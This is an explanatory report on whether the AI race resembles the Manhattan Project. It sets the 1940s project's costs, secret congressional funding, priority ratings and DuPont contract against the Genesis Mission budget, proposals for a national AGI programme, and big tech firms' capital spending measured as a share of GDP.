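# Is the AI race a new Manhattan Project? State-funded AI programmes, competition and public finance

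## What was the Manhattan Project, and how was it organised and paid for?

The Manhattan Project was the United States programme that built the first atomic bombs. The Army ran it from 1942 to 1946. It cost about $2 billion in 1940s dollars and employed about 125,000 people at its peak. Politicians, officials and commentators now compare the race to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to this programme, and some want a government to start a similar one.

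The goal of the AI race is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks. The companies pursuing it are frontier AI firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable models. They need vast amounts of processing power, or compute, to train and run those models. Whether this race resembles the Manhattan Project depends on who did the project's work, who paid for it, and on what terms.

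### From a letter to an Army project

Physicists discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of the uranium atom, at the end of 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein warned President Franklin Roosevelt that it could lead to a bomb, and that Germany might build one first. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official account published in 1945, records that the government's first funding was only $6,000, which the Army and Navy transferred early in 1940 to buy materials.

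The sums grew after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Nine days later Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's chief science adviser, met the vice-president and the secretary of war. Smyth reports that Bush estimated the next stage, mostly physics, engineering plans and pilot plants, would cost four or five million dollars. Bush also said the Army should take over once full-scale construction began.

In the middle of 1942, the United States turned its atomic bomb research into a production effort. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, argues on his blog Restricted Data that this was the decision that mattered. Several powers researched the bomb during the war, but only the United States moved to production. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Army Corps of Engineers got the job because the need for secrecy favoured the armed forces and the Corps knew how to build. The Corps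 ran the work through a new Manhattan Engineer District, whose first offices were on Broadway in New York. General Leslie Groves took command in September 1942, and Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants on 28 December.

The Project had three main sites. Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium by concentrating the rare form of the metal that a bomb needs. Hanford, Washington, made plutonium, a new element that forms when uranium sits in a reactor. Scientists at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bombs. The Army paid for both materials because nobody was sure which production method would work.

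The Manhattan Project grew from hardly any workforce in late 1942 to 125,310 active employees in June 1944, a figure Wellerstein published on Restricted Data from a once-secret personnel report. Many more people worked on it over time, since about 20% of the builders at Hanford left each month. Wellerstein estimates that about half a million people, or one American in 250, had worked on the bomb by August 1945. This estimate is rough because he assumes the same turnover every month and counts every hire as a new person. Los Alamos accounted for a couple of thousand workers at most.

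The first test took place in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August, and Japan surrendered a few days later. At the end of 1946 the Army handed the project to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission.

### Where the money went

Two totals are in circulation, and both are right. Spending to the end of 1945 came to $1.89 billion, in the breakdown that Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* takes from the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission. Adding 1946 brings the figure to about $2.2 billion, the one in the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. The breakdown to the end of 1945 looks like this:

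| Site or item | Cost (millions of dollars of the time) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford | 390 | 21% |
| Raw materials, chiefly uranium | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% |
| Total | 1,890 | 100% |

Judging by its spending, the Manhattan Project was mostly an industrial project. A single uranium plant at Oak Ridge, known as K-25, cost $512 million, nearly seven times as much as the research laboratory at Los Alamos. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, estimates that about 80% of the money went on plants to make bomb material. Wellerstein also divides the total into "plant" (73%) and "operations" (the rest). The official history does not define these terms, but "plant" probably covers construction and other one-off purchases,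 while "operations" covers wages, electricity and other running costs.

Nobody initially planned to spend $2 billion on the Manhattan Project. The Congressional Research Service cites an early estimate of about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. In *Present Status and Future Program*, Bush (1942) recommended in December that the president ask Congress for at least $315 million. According to the Department of Energy, the report Roosevelt approved that month itemised about $500 million. The final cost was about fifteen times the early estimate, although it also covered two more years.

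### How the War Department hid it

Congress has to approve US government spending, so keeping a project of this size secret required some cooperation from Congress and a good deal of ignorance within it. Roosevelt had asked Bush for "absolute secrecy". Wellerstein explains in *Documents from Restricted Data* that officials came to read this as an order to conceal even the existence of a secret.

In February 1945, Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson, who had to ask for the project's money, reminded his superior, Henry Stimson, where it had come from (Patterson, 1945, *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*). Some came from appropriations to the Corps of Engineers, and some from a fund labelled "Expediting Production", which Patterson supervised. When the War Department needed more, its officials met in closed session with the House subcommittee on military appropriations. They mentioned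 the project "in a general way" and told the members that it was the reason for the large requests. General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, also testified, off the record.

Members of one subcommittee knew that a large, secret project was consuming the budget. The Speaker of the House and other leaders knew somewhat more, since Stimson had spoken to them early in 1944. Afterwards the War Department had what the Congressional Research Service calls essentially a "blank check". Accounts differ on how much the leaders understood. The Congressional Research Service, relying partly on Groves's memoir, says they were "completely in the dark", whereas the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* cites Groves for the claim that they knew the project's importance. These accounts can both be true, since the leaders could have known the project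 was important without knowing what it was. The rest of Congress knew even less. According to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, it authorised $800 million for the project in 1944 without realising it.

Secret programmes during and after the Cold War copied the technique. Aftergood (2014) writes that the Project pioneered or refined practices including "black" budgets, which conceal what the money is for, and giving Congress minimal notice.

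### The limits of a blank cheque

The officials who ran the Manhattan Project believed its budget was limited.

The project was hard to keep secret from Congress because it had 120,000 employees, whose relatives could talk to their congressmen. By 1945, Patterson wrote, members had heard rumours of "great waste" and expensive housing, and they were growing restless about a project whose purpose nobody would tell them. Harry Truman, then a senator, led a committee on war spending that decided to visit the Hanford site, but the War Department turned it away. Truman wrote to Stimson in March 1944 that the blame for any avoidable waste would rest "squarely on the War Department".

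Albert Engel, a congressman on the military appropriations subcommittee, was harder to dissuade. Patterson had talked him out of a site visit in 1944. In February 1945 the "Expediting Production" fund ran short, and Patterson asked another House subcommittee for permission to move other Army money into it. He told its members that the Project had spent $1.2 billion so far and declined to answer several further questions. They raised no objection, but Engel did and threatened to demand an investigation. On 24 February Patterson met Engel and two friendlier colleagues and assured them that the country's most capable industrial companies were in charge of the work. He also told them that he did not know what the work was. Afterwards he advised Stimson to show Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, roads and housing, hoping this would satisfy him "for the time being".

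Six days after Patterson's memorandum, on 3 March 1945, James Byrnes raised the same worry with Roosevelt. Byrnes, who directed the Office of War Mobilization and so oversaw the whole war economy, wrote that if the Project failed, it would "be subjected to relentless investigation and criticism". Arjun Makhijani, a critic of nuclear weapons policy, quotes the sentence from the archives. Jack Madigan, a War Department official, had already made the same point, saying that Congress would investigate nothing if the bomb worked and would never investigate anything else if it failed.

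None of this capped the Project's spending, and these documents give no sign that Congress refused it any money. But officials were constrained by the expectation that, despite nearly complete wartime secrecy, they would have to answer for the money after the war unless they had produced a working bomb. Makhijani goes further and argues that this pressure helped push the government towards using the bomb. That is much harder to show, because Roosevelt's successor had other reasons to use it, including the wish to end the war quickly.

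### First call on steel and copper

In 1942, money alone was not enough to get a war programme the supplies it needed. War programmes were all competing for the same steel, copper and machine tools, which a federal agency, the War Production Board, allocated through priority ratings. Manufacturers had to accept any order that carried a rating and schedule it according to that rating.

The Manhattan Project's general rating was below AAA, the top rating, though people often say it was AAA. The Army's own history, Manhattan District (1947), lists the general rating as AA-3 in July 1942, AA-2X in March 1943 and AA-1 only in July 1944. The Army deliberately kept it level with other war construction to avoid attracting attention. On 26 September 1942, the Project gained the authority to assign AAA to particular orders when a lower rating would not get the goods in time. From June 1943, it could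 also buy machine tools and capital equipment without the Board's prior approval.

It used these powers heavily. Makhijani, citing an official Army history, notes that in some periods the Project placed more AAA ratings than all other programmes combined. The Manhattan District volume says that the Project could not have succeeded without its priority. The volume is hardly neutral, but James Conant, one of the Project's senior scientific advisers, told Groueff (1965) much the same and called the AAA rating a turning point.

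The rating also means that $2 billion understates what the Project took from the country. AAA orders were filled first, which delayed other programmes' orders, and the accounts don't include those delays.

### DuPont's dollar

The government paid for and owned the plants, but private firms, not the Army, built and operated them. This arrangement is now known as government-owned, contractor-operated. DuPont, the chemical company, built and ran Hanford. Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman operated plants at Oak Ridge. By June 1945, according to Atomic Archive, senior executives from all three firms and from Westinghouse were meeting the committee that advised the government on atomic policy.

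Few of these firms had volunteered. Most already had more war work than they could handle, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Corporate Partners* (2014) describes them as often coming in "kicking and screaming". DuPont is the best documented case. In the autumn of 1942 Groves told its executives that the outcome of the war might depend on them. They sent engineers to Chicago, where the reactor research was under way, and the engineers came back unimpressed. They thought regular production in 1945 was possible on the most favourable assumptions, but the odds were poor.

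The B Reactor Museum Association's *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford* reproduces a document in which the government and DuPont set out what the company had agreed to attempt. The plant was to make about a pound of plutonium a day, but by September 1943 only four-millionths of a pound existed. Each reactor would have 1,500 cooling tubes, and the failure of as few as 15 in the wrong places might make it useless. Radiation could make repairs impossible for months, and losing control of the process would endanger people nearby. DuPont said it was reluctant, but the government insisted, and the company signed a preliminary contract on 21 December 1942.

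The Department of Energy's *DuPont Company* describes the final agreement as a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, which repays a firm's allowed costs and adds a fee set in advance. DuPont's fee was one dollar. Critics had called the company a merchant of death for its profits in the First World War, and its leaders wanted to avoid the accusation this time. They would have taken no fee, but Groves recalled that the law required one, in a memoir passage reprinted in Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example*. The government received all patents. In return, it protected DuPont against any losses or liabilities, and Roosevelt personally initialled a letter accepting responsibility for the unusual hazards.

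Under these terms, DuPont could neither make nor lose money. Taxpayers covered any cost overruns and bore the risk that the reactors would not work or that there would be a disaster. DuPont contributed scarce engineers and demanded complete control of the job, which Groves was glad to give.

DuPont itself proposed the one-dollar fee, for reasons particular to its history, so the fee may not be typical of the Project's contracts. But a presidential directive led the Army to write an assignment of patent rights similar to DuPont's into all later contracts and to renegotiate the earlier ones, according to the Manhattan District volume on patents. By Wellerstein's count, the Project's patent office had logged 5,600 inventions by the beginning of 1947.

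DuPont had also said that it did not want to stay in the atomic weapons business. In September 1945 it asked Groves to find a replacement at Hanford. Patterson, by then secretary of war, pleaded with the company's president to reconsider, but DuPont left the following year. According to Time's *How to Make a Buck*, the government did not pay the dollar until 1950, a few weeks before DuPont announced that it had agreed to build another plant for the same fee.

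## Who compares AI with the Manhattan Project, and what do they propose?

People who compare AI with the Manhattan Project mean different things by the comparison. Some mean only that the country should hurry. Others mean a large public research programme that puts AI to work in laboratories. A smaller group expects or wants a national AI project, a single state-led effort to build the most capable AI using private companies' pooled resources. Only a national AI project would look much like the original Manhattan Project.

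### The comparison as a call for urgency

Early in 2025 Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, described the AI race as "Manhattan Project 2", meaning that the United States was in a race and had to win it. The precedent was an obvious choice for him because his department traces its origins to the Manhattan Project, as the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) recounts. But the phrase was a slogan without a budget or plan of organisation.

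President Donald Trump used the comparison in a similar way on 24 November 2025, when he signed the order creating the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

Others involved in Genesis have compared it to Apollo, the programme that landed astronauts on the Moon. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, called Genesis the largest marshalling of federal scientific resources since Apollo, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data*. Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory, one of the mission's main designers, compared its ambition to Apollo's and its urgency to the Manhattan Project's, as Jeannot (2026) reports in *The Industrialization of Research*.

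These officials borrow the Manhattan Project's urgency, but they run a research programme. In *AI is Trump's Manhattan Project*, the commentator Pippa Malmgren (2026) presents the same programme, Genesis, as the start of a scientific revolution and part of a wider attempt to take control of science from its established institutions. This view is about who should run science and doesn't depend on anyone building AGI.

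### Proposals to build AGI with state money

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of a national AI project in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected the US government to have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought officials would decide that AI was decisive for military power and that start-ups could not protect it from foreign spies. The leading AI companies and cloud providers would then join the government, more or less voluntarily, in something like a joint venture, and the core researchers would move to a secure site. Aschenbrenner was predicting such a project, but he also thought it necessary. It is too early to judge the forecast because its dates have not arrived.

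In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. This was the first of 32 recommendations in the commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 commissioners voted for. Congress created the commission in 2000 to advise it on the security consequences of trade with China.

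The commissioners proposed that Congress authorise and fund broad multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Multiyear contracts are valuable to companies that build data centres, which need years to recover the cost. The commissioners also proposed that the defense secretary give a "DX" rating, the top priority rating for defence orders, to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem".

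That rating is the modern counterpart of the AAA rating from the 1940s. The Manhattan Project used AAA for particular urgent orders, but the Commission's proposal, as worded, could cover an entire industry's supplies. If very many orders carry the top rating, they will either delay much other defence work or gain little priority from it.

The recommendation is also vague about its goal. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission defines AGI as systems at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains, and says they would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second description is closer to superintelligence, which usually means AI far more capable than the best experts in nearly every field. Congress would have to decide which of the two it was funding before it could judge whether the programme had succeeded.

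The Commission also offered no specific investment strategies (Martina and Tong, 2024). One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". Helberg was then a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a software company with large defence contracts. This is a possible conflict of interest, though it doesn't make him wrong.

The Commission proposed less than a full national AI project. Its contracts could go to many companies, and it did not ask them to pool their researchers or chips, whereas Aschenbrenner's joint venture would. Both still envisaged the state paying for AGI itself. The programme the White House launched a year later has a different aim.

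### What the Genesis Mission sets out to do

The Department of Energy leads the Genesis Mission, which aims chiefly to double the productivity of American science within a decade. Trump's order directs the department to build a computing platform that connects the national laboratories' supercomputers and secure cloud systems to the government's scientific datasets. Researchers will use the platform to train AI models for particular branches of science. They will also use AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, to test hypotheses and automate routine work. The order also describes future robotic laboratories in which AI would direct the experiments.

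Trump's order gave the secretary of energy 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and semiconductors, and 270 days to try to demonstrate the platform on one of them. By July 2026 more than 15 agencies had joined the Genesis Mission. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists challenges ranging from childhood cancer and the electricity grid to the design of nuclear weapon components.

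The Genesis order describes specialised scientific models and never mentions AGI, so Genesis is not an attempt to build AGI. Frontier AI firms still build the most capable general models, and some provide them to Genesis.

The official language can suggest otherwise. The order promises a "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization", and the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) uses the term "Super Intelligence" for its projects' work. One project will build a digital replica of a fusion machine, and another will enlarge a database of RNA structures fivefold so that researchers can train models on it. These may turn out to be excellent scientific tools, but they are far from what "superintelligence" usually means.

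Jeannot, a researcher at the French institute Inria, argues that Genesis is primarily a geopolitical decision, shaped by competition with China. He is probably right about the motive, since the order opens with a "race for global technology dominance". But a government can launch a programme to compete with a rival without making AGI its goal.

### What the companies contribute

In Genesis, companies provide much of the support to the government, whereas the Manhattan Project paid companies to work for it. At the launch, the Department of Energy listed eight collaborators: Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI, Advanced Micro Devices, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, IBM and Google. Scientific American reported at the time that outsiders did not know what each would contribute.

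A year later, companies had committed a combined $2.5 billion in compute, access to models, tokens and other support, according to Wilkinson's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (2026). Tokens are the small units of text by which AI firms charge for their models. Google promised $40 million in tokens and cloud credits, according to the American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of July 27, 2026* (AIP, 2026). Such contributions are hard to value. A credit probably costs the company less than its face value, and it introduces scientists to the company's products. The programme could spend cash on anything, so $2.5 billion of support in kind is worth less to it than $2.5 billion in cash.

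Companies can also join through the Genesis Mission Consortium, which grew from about 40 organisations in July 2026 to around 70 in November. Trump's order leaves the terms of partnership to the secretary of energy, who must draw up standard agreements for joint research and for sharing data and models. The secretary must also set policies on who owns and may sell the resulting inventions, including those from AI-directed experiments. The order requires these policies to provide for trade secrets and commercialisation, which suggests that companies will keep some of the inventions, whereas in the 1940s the government took all of DuPont's patents.

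### Five billion dollars and 278 projects

On 22 July 2026 Kratsios announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments to Genesis, and the Department of Energy named the first 278 projects. Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, reports that officials chose the projects from more than 5,000 applications and says the $5 billion funds them.

The projects' share of the money is far smaller. According to AIP, the largest award, $60 million over three years for work on AI and nuclear energy, makes up about a fifth of the funding for all 278 projects. The total is therefore about $300 million, or about 6% of the headline sum. *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, April 2026) gives a similar figure of $293 million. The average project will receive roughly $1 million.

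The projects funded with this money involve 342 institutions, including 157 companies, 142 universities and 16 of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories. In October the department added 12 larger awards totalling $159 million, averaging about $13 million each, and reported a first-year total of 297 projects.

It is harder to trace the rest of the $5 billion. The White House published no breakdown, and it described the agencies' contributions as including datasets and research facilities as well as awards. AIP's report of the July announcements identifies these federal sums:

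| Agency | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy, for research awards | over $250 million | not stated |
| Department of Defense | over $200 million | fiscal year 2026 |
| Department of Defense | over $1.3 billion | fiscal year 2027 |
| NASA | over $100 million | next few years |

Together they come to about $1.85 billion, a little over a third of the $5 billion headline figure. Other agencies presumably account for much of the rest. The largest item was defence money for 2027, which officials promised before Congress had passed a budget for that year. Much of the $5 billion was therefore money that agencies planned to spend.

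### What the White House asked for and what Congress granted

A president cannot create a budget by executive order, and seven clauses in the Genesis order make its tasks subject to funding from Congress. Before the order, Congress had already included $150 million in the 2025 budget law for AI partnerships between national laboratories and companies, according to Hill Heat's *Review of the Department of Energy Re-organization* (2025), a page openly hostile to the administration.

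The White House asked for much more for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. It proposed $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum in the Department of Energy. According to the House Science Committee, the request would have moved that money from the department's Office of Science, which pays for much of the country's basic research in physics, chemistry and related fields. Total funding for the department's science offices would have risen by only $116 million.

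| Budget line (millions of dollars) | 2026, enacted | 2027, White House request | 2027, House bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of AI and Quantum | none | 1,200 | 0 |
| Office of Science, total | 8,250 | 7,139 | 8,530 |
| of which scientific computing | 1,116 | 1,104 | 1,180 |
| of which basic energy sciences | 2,678 | 2,146 | 2,780 |
| of which biological and environmental research | 854 | 396 | 800 |

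House appropriators reversed the shift, giving the new office nothing and the Office of Science $1.39 billion more than the White House wanted. They said they supported Genesis, but they asked for more detail on its costs and infrastructure needs, according to the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026), and for a briefing on how much support it would need in future, according to AIP.

The Senate committee also declined to fund the $1.2 billion office. In draft bills released in November, it recommended at most about $467.8 million for Genesis-related work across three Energy Department offices, Wilkinson reports. That is about 39% of what the White House sought for the new office, though the comparison is inexact because the office would also have handled quantum technology. Neither chamber's version is law. The department is still operating at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap measure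 that expires on 11 December 2026.

Genesis has nothing like the "blank check" that the Manhattan Project had in 1944. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs Genesis, told Wilkinson that "we are limited by funding" and that he had no higher priority than Congress. According to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), he also rejects reports that his office is diverting research money to Genesis. The budget request helps explain why scientists worry about this, because it would have cut biological and environmental research by more than half in the same year that it created the AI office.

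### Apollo and Warp Speed as models

Some people who want a large state programme for AGI think the Manhattan Project is the wrong model. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, make the fullest case for following the Apollo programme instead. Matt Chessen is a former US diplomat at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and Craig Martell was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer. Writing for the legal and security site Lawfare, they estimate that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost about 0.4% of national income a year, equivalent to $100 billion today. They set no budget for their own proposal.

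Chessen and Martell object mainly to secrecy. The Manhattan Project was a classified military effort to build one weapon, whereas they expect AGI to be useful almost everywhere, like electricity. They argue that a country gains most by getting AI into ordinary use, and that people will not adopt a technology they distrust. They say nuclear power lost public trust partly because of its association with the bomb, even though it caused only 11 deaths in the United States over 70 years. They also doubt that the United States would win a contest over how much each country can build, because China builds power stations much faster.

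An Apollo-style programme would therefore be public and civilian. It would help small businesses adopt AI, through offices like those that advise American farmers, and aim at practical uses such as health care and education. It would also pay for safety research, shared data and new power plants, and include diplomacy with China to keep the competition from turning military.

The argument about adoption is good, but the comparison with Apollo is less convincing. Apollo had a single goal that anyone could check, landing a person on the Moon and bringing them back safely, while this proposal has at least seven. Apollo was also a race against the Soviet Union, which makes it an odd choice of evidence that an open, civilian programme calms a rivalry. Chessen and Martell's proposal looks more like a broad industrial and education policy that uses Apollo's name for its prestige.

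An AI programme could follow the looser model of Operation Warp Speed, the US programme of 2020 for Covid-19 vaccines. The government backed several companies' vaccines at once and agreed to buy doses before anyone knew which vaccines would work. A similar AI programme would leave the frontier AI firms separate, share the cost of several technical approaches and promise to buy the results. It would preserve competition, which a national AI project might end, and the state would not have to manage research that it understands less well than the firms do.

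It would be harder for a government to commit to buying AGI than a vaccine. A clinical trial can show whether a vaccine protects people, and the buyer can count the doses, but there is no agreed test for AGI, as the Commission's own definition shows. The government would first have to specify what it was buying, and companies would then have a strong incentive to build to that description. A Warp Speed for narrower products, such as AI that finds flaws in critical software, would avoid most of this problem, but it would not be a programme to build AGI.

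### What state money is supposed to change

Supporters of a state programme argue that a government that wants AGI for national security can keep funding AI after a company would stop because its investors no longer expect to earn their money back. The government could finance several methods at once, as the Army did when it paid for both uranium and plutonium, and accept that most will fail. If its budget had no limit, the argument goes, developers would choose methods by how soon they would work rather than by how profitable they would be.

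The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission comes close to this position. It recommended contracts and funding "at a pace and scale consistent with the goal of U.S. AGI leadership". That wording includes no sum and no test of commercial return, so in principle the budget could be as large as the goal requires. But the Commission did not call for unlimited money, and its recommendation does not explain how such funding would change the research itself.

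Chessen and Martell do explain one way, and it needs much less money. They observe that private investment leans heavily towards generative AI, which produces text and images, so they want the government to fund other approaches that might lead to better AGI, partly as insurance in case China finds a different route that works. Their argument depends on the state funding research that companies neglect, which a modest budget could do. Even an enormous budget might not do so if it paid the same companies for more of the same work.

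## How does AI spending compare with the Manhattan Project's, and how much of it is public?

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft will together spend about $730 billion on capital projects in 2026, almost all of it private money. As a share of the US economy, that is more than five times what the Manhattan Project cost in its most expensive year. This ratio depends heavily on the measure used, and the private share depends on what counts as public.

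### What the bomb would cost today

The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion, which the Congressional Research Service converts to $22 billion at 2008 prices. Prices have risen by about half since then, making it roughly $33 billion today. The four companies spent that much every fifteen days in the third quarter of 2026.

That comparison is accurate, but it makes the Manhattan Project look far smaller than it was. Adjusting for inflation shows what the same steel, concrete and labour would cost today. It doesn't account for the growth of the economy that supplies them. The US economy is about ten times larger in real terms than it was in 1945, so the country could now fund a $33 billion project without the scramble for steel and copper of the 1940s.

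The project's cost as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, gives a better sense of the effort. US GDP was about $225 billion a year in 1944 and 1945, so the whole project cost roughly 1% of one year's GDP. The same share today would be about $325 billion, ten times the project's inflation-adjusted cost.

Totals can also mislead, because a modest programme can cost a lot if it lasts long enough. Federal research on energy technology cost $118 billion over 35 years, at 2008 prices, more than five times the cost of the bomb. But its spending peaked at only 0.1% of GDP.

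In its peak year, the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of GDP and 1% of federal spending, according to the Congressional Research Service. These figures imply that federal spending was about 40% of GDP, as one would expect in a world war. It is now under a quarter of GDP, so 1% of federal spending would be only about $75 billion. Share of GDP is the safer comparison because it does not depend on the size of the rest of the government.

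Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, put 0.4% of GDP at about $122 billion, which implies a GDP of $30.5 trillion. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) gives an annual growth rate of 6.2% for that quarter, without adjusting for inflation, but that was a strong quarter. If growth has averaged 5% to 6% a year since the middle of 2025, GDP is now about $32.5 trillion, and 0.4% of it is about $130 billion. This is an estimate based on a rounded percentage, so the true figure could be anywhere from $115 billion to $145 billion.

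Berg and Ho also give a higher benchmark, putting spending at the peak of the Apollo programme at about 0.8% of GDP. The Congressional Research Service puts Apollo's peak at 0.4%, the same as the Manhattan Project's. The higher figure covers all of NASA, while the lower one covers only Apollo, which received $3.0 billion in 1966.

That explains only part of the gap. The Congressional Research Service gives NASA's total funding for 1966 as $4.5 billion, or about 0.6% of GDP. The federal budget's historical tables show NASA's outlays that year as about $5.9 billion, which does come to 0.8%. For a single programme like the bomb, 0.4% is the right comparison. A budget equal to the share of GDP that NASA spent in 1966 would be about $260 billion today.

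### What four companies are spending

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks the four companies' capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. It uses their quarterly results and the forecasts they give investors.

| Company (billions of dollars) | 2026 guidance, January | 2026 guidance, October | Spent in third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 78.7 |
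| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 51.4 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 | 34.9 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (estimate) | 170 | about 45 |
| Total | over 640 | 720–740 | over 210 |

(Microsoft's third-quarter figure is what remains after subtracting the other three from the total.)

The middle of the October range, $730 billion, is about 2.2% of US GDP, or five and a half times the Manhattan Project's peak share. By the same measure, spending in the third quarter alone exceeded the Project's peak year by more than half. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, also expects more than $720 billion, nearly three times the level of two years ago. That implies the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, or about 0.9% of GDP, which was already above the Manhattan Project's peak share.

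The companies' spending has not yet peaked, whereas funding for both the Manhattan Project and Apollo rose and then fell quickly. Amazon and Google both expect to spend considerably more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely. At the end of September, Google alone had future purchase commitments of $924 billion, about seven times the figure for the Manhattan Project's peak year, though the payments will be spread over several years. The companies' free cash flow, the cash left over after such spending, has fallen by 70% in a year, so they may have to borrow more to continue spending at this rate.

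These figures have made most earlier discussion of a national AI project outdated. In July 2025, Berg and Ho used $244 billion a year as the budget for an ambitious project, noting that this was already in line with the trend in sales to American companies by Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips. Fifteen months later, four companies together were spending nearly that much in a quarter.

Matching the Manhattan Project's share of GDP would therefore no longer make a government the largest spender on AI, even in its own country. But a government could put everyone's chips to work on one project, which competing companies do not do. Berg and Ho estimated that pooling would give the largest American project four or five times as much compute as it would otherwise have, without any additional chips.

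### How much of this is American, and how much is AI?

The companies' totals are worldwide and cover more than AI, most clearly at Amazon. Its cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of its $78.7 billion in spending in the third quarter, or 65%, and much of the rest presumably went on warehouses and deliveries. If that proportion held all year, removing Amazon's other businesses would cut the four companies' total by about $77 billion, to around $650 billion, which is still five times the Manhattan Project's peak.

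Other deductions are harder to make because the companies do not report how much of their spending is for AI in the United States. But more than four-fifths of the $730 billion would have to be spent abroad or on things other than AI for the remainder to fall to $130 billion. That seems unlikely, since Google, for example, describes the vast majority of its capital spending as infrastructure to support its AI investments.

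National statistics provide a check that excludes foreign data centres. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) adds up what businesses in the United States spend on computers, telecoms equipment and the shells of data centres. This spending was 2.5% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, compared with a stable average of 1.3% between 2009 and 2024.

Not all of that 2.5% is for AI, because offices would have bought computers anyway. The increase of 1.2 percentage points, or about $390 billion a year, is probably the fairest single basis for comparison. It is three times the Manhattan Project's peak share, a considerably smaller multiple than company totals give. The increase could still overstate AI spending if other computer spending has also grown, or understate it if AI has displaced some of that other spending.

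Klein also finds that six companies, the same four plus Oracle and SpaceX, were spending at a rate of $1 trillion a year in the third quarter. The total excludes OpenAI and Anthropic. Both plan to invest heavily in data centres, but for now they mostly rent compute from the six, so adding their bills would count much of the same equipment twice.

AI investment contributed a lot to US growth in the third quarter, but Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) notes that the net effect was more modest because so much of the spending went on imported goods. Most of the extra money has gone to a handful of suppliers, and half of those Klein names are in Asia: Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea, and TSMC in Taiwan.

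A comparison of what each effort costs should include imports, since an American company that buys a Taiwanese chip still pays for it. But imports should be subtracted when comparing how much American labour and material each effort uses. On that measure, the AI boom takes up less of the United States' resources than its share of GDP suggests.

In another respect, the comparison understates AI spending. The Manhattan Project's total included its running costs, whereas companies' capital expenditure leaves out most of theirs, including the salaries of AI researchers.

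Even a full account of AI spending would combine the development of new AI with the running of existing models. Every dollar of the Manhattan Project went towards a weapon that did not yet exist. Data centres also run today's models for paying customers, and Meta says its Muse models are very compute-intensive to run. Only part of the $730 billion goes towards building more advanced AI, and the companies do not publish how much. The AI industry is much larger than the Manhattan Project was, but the effort to build AGI may not be larger by the same factor.

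### Washington's share

If agencies spent the Genesis Mission's $5 billion in a single year, that spending would be about 4% of the Manhattan Project's peak, measured as a share of GDP. Actual annual spending will be lower because some of the money is for later years. Darío Gil, the mission's director, described the mission to Wilkinson as "a decade-long endeavor".

Congress would have to raise the Senate committee's $467.8 million ceiling for 2027 about 280-fold to match the Manhattan Project's annual budget at its peak. The four companies spend $467.8 million in under six hours.

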